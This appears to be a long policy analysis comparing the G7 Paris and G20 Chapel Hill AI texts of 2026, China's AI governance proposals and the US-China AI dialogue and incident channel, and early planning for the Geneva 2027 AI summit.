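The G7's digital ministers agreed an AI text in Paris on 29 May 2026, under the French presidency. The G20's innovation ministers agreed another at their meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, under the American presidency. Every G7 member also belongs to the G20, so the same seven governments and the EU negotiated both texts. Their Paris text puts "Secure AI" first and lists cyber-attacks and chemical and biological capabilities among the dangers. The text they agreed with China, India, Brazil and others in Chapel Hill is mostly about growth, skills and lighter regulation.

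### "AI safety" in London, "secure AI" in Paris

The heading on AI that G7 ministers agreed in Paris is "Promoting Secure AI", and their declaration uses "safe" and "safety" only about children online (G7, 2026). The G7 therefore did not return to the language of AI safety. Japan's Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) reproduces the heading correctly, but the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a web page introducing the text, lists "AI safety" as the first of its four subjects. A UK government press release, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, also promised "safe AI growth". The web page's use of "AI safety" is a little odd, since Britain had removed "safety" from its own institute's name a year earlier.

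In the section on secure AI, ministers recognised risks from "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities", and the possibility that malicious actors will misuse AI for cyber-attacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". "Secure" therefore still covers accidents and attacks that use AI, as well as attacks on AI systems. Together these are most of what the UK government called AI safety in 2023. The hospital attack would count as malicious cyber activity and, if the developer had built the safeguards badly, as the result of a design flaw. Ministers did not mention loss of control, bias or military use.

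The ministers promised much less than their list of dangers suggests. They "will initiate discussions" on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, involving the OECD and members of the renamed network of safety institutes. They also "plan to continue discussions" on detecting AI-generated content. Their order of priorities is less clear than the headings imply, because in their opening paragraphs they put "particular emphasis" on openness and on the use of AI by small firms, "while ensuring that AI is secure".

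### The Hiroshima process

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 members started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Italy and Canada, which held the next two presidencies, advanced a reporting framework to accompany the code. Under the framework, companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

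In Paris, ministers commended the revised framework and reported "significantly broader private sector engagement", but gave no number. In February, GPAI (2026), the partnership through which the OECD supports the framework, had made wider participation and easier use a priority.

Because developers answer common questions, their reports are easier to compare than the safety frameworks promised at Seoul, which each company writes in its own way. But companies face no penalty for not reporting, and those that do report decide for themselves how much testing is enough. After the hospital attack, an investigator could use the report to check what the developer had claimed about cyber misuse, but not to show that the developer had broken a rule.

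The process began in 2023 with the aim of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which ministers in Paris changed to "secure, responsible and trustworthy". GPAI's February statement kept "safe". GPAI's two co-chairs, ministers from Singapore and South Korea, issued the statement as their own summary, so they presumably did not need every member to approve the wording.

### Why the G7 put security first

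In December 2025, the G7 governments met in Montréal under Canada's presidency to advance their priorities in "economic competitiveness and prosperity" (G7, 2025). The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) shows that "AI for growth" was then at the top of their list. No published document explains why security came first less than six months later.

In the Paris declaration, ministers say that work by the G7's Cyber Working Group, which was studying AI that year, "informed" their discussions. Cyber officials had reason to worry about Mythos, an Anthropic model developed to find flaws in code so that defenders can fix them. Experts feared that it could also greatly speed up attacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

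On 12 June, two weeks after the ministers met and too late to affect their text, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, citing national security. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Techpartner.news describes a narrower order, to block foreign nationals from using them. In either case, the other G7 governments learned, days before their leaders met in Evian, that the US government could cut off technology they depended on.

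At the Evian summit of 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let chosen countries or companies outside the United States use restricted American models to build cyber defences. "Trusted" here meant foreigners the US government was willing to supply, much as Vance had used the idea in Paris in 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session, along with AI executives from every G7 country and one from India. Bitter quotes an agreement among leaders on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which is close to what governments wanted at Bletchley.

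According to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister from host country France, wanted to go further on the sustainability of data centres, but the United States had reservations. She called it "a huge step" that the Americans had accepted the need to discuss the subject at all.

### From Johannesburg to Chapel Hill

The G20's previous text on AI was very different. Leaders asked for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in the G20 (2025) declaration, adopted in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025. They linked it to human rights, transparency, fairness, human oversight and the reduction of bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). They recognised the role of the UN and welcomed a voluntary initiative to give African countries better access to computing power, skills and data.

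The United States boycotted South Africa's G20 summit, partly because it disliked the theme of "solidarity, equality, sustainability". allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) reported that Argentina also opposed the declaration. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced that an "overwhelming majority" of the members present had adopted it, according to SAIIA's *G20 Leaders’ Declaration Adopted at South Africa Summit*. *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (Sidiropoulos, 2025) concluded that a state cannot veto a G20 text by staying away.

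The United States took over the G20 presidency and announced three themes, the first of which was "removing regulatory burdens", according to the G20 Research Group. It also excluded South Africa from the year's meetings and invited Poland as a guest. Days before the handover, the Atlantic Council commentary *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* had argued that the Johannesburg language could last because governance norms, once set, are "sticky", and that the United States might have to live with rules written by others.

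In Chapel Hill, ministers acknowledged the G20's 2019 AI Principles but did not mention the Johannesburg declaration. The G20's Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026) contains the phrase "secure and trustworthy" six times and does not call for "safe" AI. The word "safety" appears once, in a list of product data that trading partners might compare. The ministers referred to "fundamental freedoms" instead of human rights and did not mention the UN.

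| Question | G7, Paris, May 2026 | G20, Chapel Hill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected? | Trust in AI, children online, a resilient digital sector | Growth, job prospects, national sovereignty, intellectual property, supply chains |
| From what? | Design flaws, cyber vulnerabilities, misuse by malicious actors, deceptive AI-generated content | "Outdated or inflexible regulatory approaches", missing skills, trade barriers, unnamed "risks" |
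| By what remedy? | Voluntary company reports, comparable risk assessments, talks among experts | Research funding, trials under relaxed rules, existing regulation, training |
| Who must act? | Governments, digital services and developers that choose to report | Each government at home; companies as investors and trainers |
| What is left out? | Loss of control, bias, military use | Misuse, loss of control, tests for dangerous capabilities, military use |

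Ministers came closest to setting a condition near the start of the statement, where they wrote that new technologies will strengthen growth "when deployed in a secure and reliable manner". They did not define "secure" or say who should check, and they added later that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Although consumers can judge whether a model writes good letters, they cannot easily tell whether it would help somebody break into a hospital.

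Ministers also agreed on nine AI Prosperity Objectives, all concerned with skills and work, which promote apprenticeships, retraining, AI lessons for schoolchildren and training for their teachers. Companies and universities can sign the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a one-page pledge to invest in training "on a voluntary basis". Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Compact contains no commitments about companies' AI models.

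### What the G20 said about new regulators

Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, thought this approach effective because Washington could prevent rules without proposing any. After the meeting, TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that the push had succeeded.

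The agreed text is milder than this headline. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers neither support nor oppose new regulators. They "aim to" apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", and to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. Rozen (2026) saw prepared remarks in which Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said countries would "reserve" new regulation for such considerations. "Reserve" rules out other new regulation more clearly than "focus" does. Other governments may have softened the text, or Kratsios may have been paraphrasing it.

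TechRepublic also reported that members had backed rules for demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had asked for this at the meeting. Under the Principles, however, a government may write new rules for a danger that is novel and not covered by existing law, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

After the hospital attack, a government following the Principles would first apply its computer crime law and its rules for hospital networks. If neither covered a developer whose model had written the attack code, the government could regulate developers and create an agency to do it. The EU can comply just as easily, since its AI Act is now an existing legal framework.

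The Principles still favour deregulation. They ask governments to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" and to allow regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator waives some rules. The G20's "testing" is mostly meant to bring products to market sooner, whereas governments at Bletchley wanted tests to find out whether a model was dangerous.

### Differences that stayed open

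Governments did not settle whether anyone should examine advanced models before release. In Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the EU was working on a plan for such testing and for giving trusted partners access, and was still discussing the subject in the G7. The Trump administration had an unpublished voluntary framework, which it did not plan to release, that could give officials up to 30 days with a model. Sam Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model under the framework.

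The American position was also less settled at home than its diplomats implied. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the administration was debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The administration wanted other countries to avoid new institutions of this kind.

Virkkunen played down the difference between Europe and the United States, saying that American state laws and court cases often lead to similar safeguards. That may be true of consumer products such as chatbots, but lawsuits usually follow harm, whereas testing before release is meant to prevent it. Canada had signalled before the meeting that it wanted to balance innovation with public trust and safety, but the text uses the word "trustworthy" without mentioning safety. Ministers also left disputes over copyright and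 AI to each member's own legal process.

### What governments outside the G7 obtained and gave up

No public record shows who asked for which clause, so the only evidence is the final wording. Ministers took account of "different levels of development", supported "domestic technological capabilities" and promised benefits for "all our peoples" more than ten times. They also asked members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology. Both developing countries and China could welcome these phrases. The sovereignty clause also suited the United States, although the EU could cite it the next time Washington objects to European digital law.

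China's agreement is the most informative, because its finance officials were refusing other American wording that same week. At the G20 finance meeting in Asheville, also in North Carolina, China rejected four of 17 paragraphs, according to *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026). It objected to the phrase "non-market policies" and to any mention of critical minerals. The Chapel Hill statement contains neither, and refers instead to "policies and practices that may affect fair market competition" and "sectors of strategic importance". The Americans seem either to have written a text that China could accept or to have changed it until China did. China also had a diplomatic reason to agree, because Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington three weeks later.

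Perhaps in exchange, governments outside the G7 lost most of what they had obtained in Johannesburg, including the UN's role, the initiative for Africa, and the language on fairness and bias. South Africa lost the most and had no say. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 normally has 21 members, and the ministers more carefully described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

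### Business, think tanks and civil society

Both forums have engagement groups, networks that represent business, trade unions, researchers and others. In Paris, G7 ministers thanked the groups representing business, technology companies, youth, labour and think tanks, "among others", but did not name the Civil 7, which represents civil society organisations.

The groups' formal statements came too late to change the G7 text. TECH7 (2026), the technology industry's declaration, asked for "secure, innovative, and reliable digital ecosystems" and appeared the day before ministers met. B7's *Business at Crossroads* (2026), published by the business group in June, puts competitiveness first and asks for predictable regulation. Both groups could have made their views known earlier, and the TECH7 had held a summit in October 2025. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, had a more visible effect,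 since ministers credited it with helping to develop a G7 document on what "open" AI means.

South Africa's G20 AI task force had thanked civil society and the groups for business, think tanks and media in a G20 statement translated by the Japanese government. The United States then cut most engagement groups from the 2026 process, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump’s 2026 G20 Agenda*. Think tanks organised their own unofficial group, which Brookings' *Informal T20* describes. The group's programme, published by the Stimson Center (2026), included an event in New York in late September, after the ministers had finished.

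The business group, B20, kept its official status, with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as its American host. The Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026) praised the result on the day it appeared, but the B20 summit was not until November. Large companies had earlier access because the G20 hosts invited their leaders to address ministers directly, while a handful of protesters stood outside. According to Rozen and Whittington, Elon Musk criticised EU regulation, Mark Zuckerberg asked countries not to restrict models with publicly available weights, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for safety tests.

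These speeches probably changed little. Kratsios told reporters on the first afternoon that China had already signed the Principles, and Hassabis's tests are not in them. However, Rozen and Whittington note that the American aims largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted. If the companies influenced the text, they most likely did so beforehand, through the US government.

### Did the host matter more than the members?

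The two G7 meetings come closest to a controlled comparison, because the host changed between Montréal and Paris but the membership did not. The first heading changed from growth to security. In the G20, the United States announced the theme of removing regulatory burdens before the year's first meeting, and it became the statement's first pillar, "Pro-Innovation Policy Frameworks". Both cases suggest that hosts largely decide a text's topics and their order.

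In this small sample, American endorsement of a text predicts the omission of "safe" better than the identity of the host does. France led the Paris summit of February 2025, whose statement kept "safe" but did not mention cyber-attacks or weapons. Fifteen months later, another French-led text mentioned both dangers and dropped "safe". The United States had refused the first text and agreed to the second. It also endorsed the New Delhi declaration and the Chapel Hill statement, neither of which calls for "safe" AI. The Johannesburg declaration, adopted without the United States, does call for it. No document shows an American official asking for "safe" to be dropped from the second French-led text or from the New Delhi text.

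The choice of ministry also affects the framing. The G20 (2026) finance statement from Asheville, issued under the same presidency a day before the Chapel Hill text, highlights the use of AI in fraud, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. Finance ministers regularly deal with fraud, while the role of innovation ministers is to promote new products.

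The G20 leaders' summit will show whether heads of government keep the Chapel Hill wording. They are due to meet at Trump's Doral resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and local experts expect AI to be a major topic, according to *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026). The leaders had published nothing on AI by 5 December. The United States will also take over the G7 presidency in 2027. If the G7's membership stays the same and security is no longer at the top of its digital ministers' text, there will be stronger evidence that the host influences the wording.

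## China's proposals and the US-China talks of 2026

China endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration, which was about safety, and the New Delhi declaration, which used "secure" in place of "safe". Chinese usually uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safe" and "secure". Since 2023 China has also made its own proposals for governing AI, and in September 2026 it agreed with the United States to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

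### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* means freedom from danger of any kind. The noun before it usually shows whether to translate it as "safety" or "security", so *guojia anquan* is national security and *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity. English speakers distinguish food safety (the food is not poisonous) from food security (there is enough of it) by changing the second word, while Chinese speakers change the word for food and keep *anquan*. They don't usually vary the term for AI in this way, so *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean AI safety or either sense of AI security.

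A sentence from November 2026 shows the difficulty. Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific group APEC. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, and then:

> 防范人工智能安全风险，确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下

Translated literally, this means "guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) has "safety" in the headline and "AI security risks" in the line below. The clause on human control favours "safety", since loss of control was one of the two safety risks discussed at Bletchley. But the report also appears on the website of China's internet regulator, whose full Chinese name contains *anquan* in the sense of cybersecurity. Officials there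 could reasonably take "*anquan* risks" to mean attacks on AI systems, and Xi may well have meant both safety and security.

Official translators also use both "safety" and "security". The English title of the regulator's main document on AI risk is "AI Safety Governance Framework". But in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English text of Xi's keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he asked countries to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable".

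Translation from English into Chinese also changes meaning. The Chinese title of the UN's 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI translates "safe" as *anquan* and "secure" as *kekao*, which means reliable. A Chinese translator could give the same name to the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" in New Delhi and the declaration's paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI". The choice between "safety" and "security" in an English version of a Chinese statement is therefore weak evidence of the intended meaning, and the remedies proposed in the statement are a better guide.

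### What China wants to secure

The Chinese government released the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It gave state sovereignty more prominence than any declaration from the AI summit series has. Under the initiative, anyone supplying AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's internal affairs, political system or social order. By this standard, a foreign chatbot that criticises a government could be a security problem even if it works as its developer intended.

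The Initiative also covers concerns that the governments at Bletchley shared, including human control of AI and misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Unlike them, China included military AI, asking states, and major powers in particular, to develop and use it prudently and responsibly. It also claimed that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, which supports its position on export controls. The Initiative opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, though it does not name the United States or its restrictions on advanced chips.

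China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. It is longer and more practical, and much of it concerns computing infrastructure, data, common standards and help for developing countries. Sovereignty remains a principle but takes up less space. On *anquan*, the plan calls for grading risks by type and severity, testing systems, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. Its language on export controls is milder, with a general call to reduce technical barriers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes China's documents together as balancing development with safety and addressing the risk of losing control of the technology.

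At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. He wanted equal access to AI and warned that it could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He named the short supply of chips as one of the obstacles. Four months later, Zeng and colleagues still called the organisation a proposal.

The organisation's present membership is unclear. Asia Times (2026) reported that China "forged AI partnerships with 28 nations", mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. A partnership with China is not membership of the organisation, so 28 is at best a rough indication of how many countries might join.

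In his Shanghai speech that day, Xi asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to strengthen "the line of security". In the next sentence he opposed overstretching national security, presumably referring to the chip controls that Washington justifies on national security grounds. He was therefore asking governments to apply *anquan* more strictly to AI systems but less broadly to trade.

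### Companies, institutes and state bodies

The Chinese government published no list of contributors with the Initiative or the Action Plan. For the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, the internet regulator said that the national computer emergency centre had led the drafting under its guidance, together with specialist AI bodies, research institutes and companies. The state thus chose the participants and kept control of the text, but companies helped draft it rather than only commenting afterwards.

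The report by Zeng and colleagues shows in more detail who takes part in such work. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body that grew out of a Chinese government event. Contributors came from technology companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Lenovo, ZTE and MiniMax, the state telecommunications operators, the online arms of state media, universities, China's domain name registry, and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. Foreign contributors included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had criticised the Paris summit and who co-led the project. The smaller group that wrote the text came from the conference's own staff, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads.

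The list of contributors includes no defence ministry, trade union or human rights organisation, and does not show who contributed text and who only commented. The report is not government policy, but its recommendations are close to China's official positions. It proposes a framework centred on the UN, and says that export controls and "technological blockades" have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chinese companies that need foreign chips have their own reason to make that argument, so they may agree with the state on this point without being pressured.

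### Which summit texts China endorsed

| Text | Endorsed by China? | What is known of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | China recommended working through the UN |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Britain invited China despite objections at home |
| Safety testing statement, Bletchley, November 2023 | No | A smaller group of mostly allied governments agreed it |
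| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | No official reason known |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | No official reason known; only the first refers to "democratic values" |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | No | Observers suggested strategic reasons |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No official reason known |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | China gave no official reason |
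| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | No official reason known |
| G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement, Chapel Hill, September 2026 | Yes | The text avoided wording China rejected at the finance meeting that week |

China has endorsed the main civilian declaration at three of the four AI summits, but only the first of the three REAIM texts. The subject of each text and the governments behind it explain this record better than the English vocabulary does, because China has accepted texts about safety, trust and security alike. It tends to endorse broad civilian texts open to many governments, and to stay out of texts that a small Western-led group has agreed or that concern its armed forces. The Seoul ministers' statement fits this pattern least well, because China did not endorse it despite its longer list of endorsers.

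### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in their accounts, both governments called the talks "constructive", but the United States complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

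Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the talks in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

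The choice of forum put economic officials in charge. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade talks for China. Defence ministries worked separately on a memorandum about crisis communications between the two armed forces. Neither government is known to have consulted civil society. Companies had an informal route. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a social media commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), which is linked to Chinese state television, cites the commentator's conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, a Californian state senator and a leading participant in unofficial "Track 2" talks. Those conversations do not show what negotiators heard.

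### The two readouts compared

Xi's state visit ended on Friday, 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet that night, and the Chinese government released a one-page statement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both documents.

| Line | White House | Chinese government, English version |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The two countries "established" a dialogue | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
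| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages are otherwise so similar that officials must have agreed on the wording. The difference in dates is small, but a meeting in October would have fit only the American version.

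"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all artificial intelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a literal reader of the fact sheet might conclude that the two governments had agreed to discuss only future machines. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government's own texts do not support this. Xinhua's report of the November meeting uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" once, when summarising Trump's remarks, and the ordinary term for AI when summarising Xi's, so Xi may have agreed only to Trump's use of the term.

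Neither passage contains the words "safety", "security" or "trust". The Chinese wording of the agreement, as given in China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), doesn't contain *anquan* either. CBS News and the Associated Press added "safety" in their headlines, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), as some journalists had done with the New Delhi declaration. The two governments had agreed to talk about "risks" and "incidents", neutral words that let them avoid deciding what kind of risk they meant.

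### What counts as an incident

The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese commentary from Yuyuan Tantian instead gave the examples of models that escape or that people can no longer control. The commentary called for officials to settle in November which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.

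The hospital attack might fit only one of these two descriptions. The United States might well treat it as a national security threat, but it would not be a case of a model escaping control, because a human intruder directed it. The difference between the two descriptions is probably negotiable, since Xi told Trump in September that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

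Deciding who judges how serious an incident is may be harder. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article by Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese business website Huxiu, identifies this as the main unsettled question and says China insists on reciprocity so that Washington cannot set the threshold alone. The article also suggests a reason for the channel. On 18 September, CNN had reported that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that spring, during the war with Iran, to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed the mistake.

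Because the New York talks came two days after CNN's report, Wang infers that this near miss led to the channel. The inference is weak, since the leaders had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, Reuters had reported the plan for one in July, and neither government has linked the two events. The case is still a good test of the channel's scope, because officers nearly acted on a false answer without any attack or escaped model being involved. A call to Beijing could have helped correct the error, but American officers would have had to doubt the report first, or reveal an operation they wanted to keep secret.

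### Did the November round take place?

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 10 November he said the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

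Trump and Xi discussed AI in their hour-long meeting on 19 November, but there is no public evidence that officials held a separate round of talks. Xinhua's Chinese-language report mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. It quotes Xi as saying that communication between the two countries' teams "must also keep up", but he was speaking about relations in general. Five days after the meeting, a photo caption beside an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. By 5 December neither government was known to have published results. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

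The main reported result comes only from the American side. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a program that selects a single target, while the last would cover the start of a campaign but perhaps none of the thousands of decisions that follow. An army's cyber-attack on one hospital might not qualify as major.

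The Chinese report contains no such agreement. Xi's sentence about human control covers all AI and does not mention armed forces. Bessent may have been describing this general principle in military terms, or the leaders may have agreed to something that China chose not to publish. China has not confirmed the agreement, so the claim rests on the American account. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) calls for the same caution, because the phrase "minimum guardrails" is also missing from the Chinese report. At the APEC meeting that day, Trump opposed global rules for AI.

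### Sceptical and hopeful readings

Sceptics can point to how little the governments have built. As late as 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also suspect each other's motives. Asia Times describes Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and who expected tighter controls to follow. The US government did tighten controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

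Some American officials also want to keep the talks narrow. Michael Kratsios wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI talks with China in the Biden White House, recommends a targeted dialogue alongside "maximum pressure" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

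Optimists argue that the two countries share some dangers despite their rivalry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted before the May summit that American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. People could misuse either country's models to cause harm anywhere. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, cites Chinese officials' statements against loss of control and "autonomous machine killing" as encouraging. Such statements show that the subject is acceptable in Beijing,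 but they require little commitment from the officials who make them.

The channel's failure to define an incident is probably a less serious weakness than critics suggest. Some observers compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked without a list of qualifying events. A government used it when a misunderstanding seemed dangerous enough. If a model built in Shenzhen had helped to shut down an American hospital, Beijing could quickly say that the Chinese state was not behind the attack, and the two sides could argue about definitions later. The lack of named staff matters more, because a warning is useless if nobody with authority receives it.

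The comparison with the hotline also fails because the American and Soviet governments controlled their own missiles, whereas private companies build and run most advanced AI models. A government can warn the other side only about incidents it knows of, and a developer may be slow to report an embarrassing failure. Abiri suggests in Caixin that the next round should discuss what developers must do before they release a system, and Bessent's plan to exchange practice on testing is similar. Requiring developers to report serious incidents to their own government would help the channel more directly, and each country could do this without waiting for the other.

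## Geneva 2027: consultation before the summit and the dispute over its scope

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government has already chosen a theme, consulted outsiders and heard objections from parliament, so the choice of words can be traced almost from the beginning. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) is a set of internal papers released under Swiss freedom of information law, dating from June 2025 to about the end of that year. UVEK is the ministry responsible for the environment and communications, and EDA is the foreign ministry.

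### The official plan

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, announced its plan for the summit on 12 August 2026. Its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The environment and communications ministry leads the preparations, working with the foreign ministry, the ministry for economic affairs, education and research, and "other federal agencies". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, coordinates the work as the government's delegate.

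The second priority brings back the word "safe", which governments had left out of the New Delhi declaration, but the word does not seem to matter much to the Swiss. The Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026) uses all three adjectives once, then drops "safe" and keeps "responsible and trustworthy". ICTjournal's French-language report, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), also has only two, "fiables et responsables" (reliable and responsible).

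The government puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs. Britain estimates that it spent about 43 million on Bletchley. UVEK and EDA hoped to save money by inviting ministers instead of heads of government, who need far more security, and by holding the event around the time of AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's large annual conference in Geneva.

### Where the theme came from

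The ideas in the summit's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", predate the consultation. In June 2025, 14 months before the government announced the theme, the two ministries told the Federal Council that a summit would show Switzerland's commitment to digital governance that promotes "both trust and innovation" ("sowohl Vertrauen als auch Innovation"). They also called Switzerland a "bridge-builder" between the great powers.

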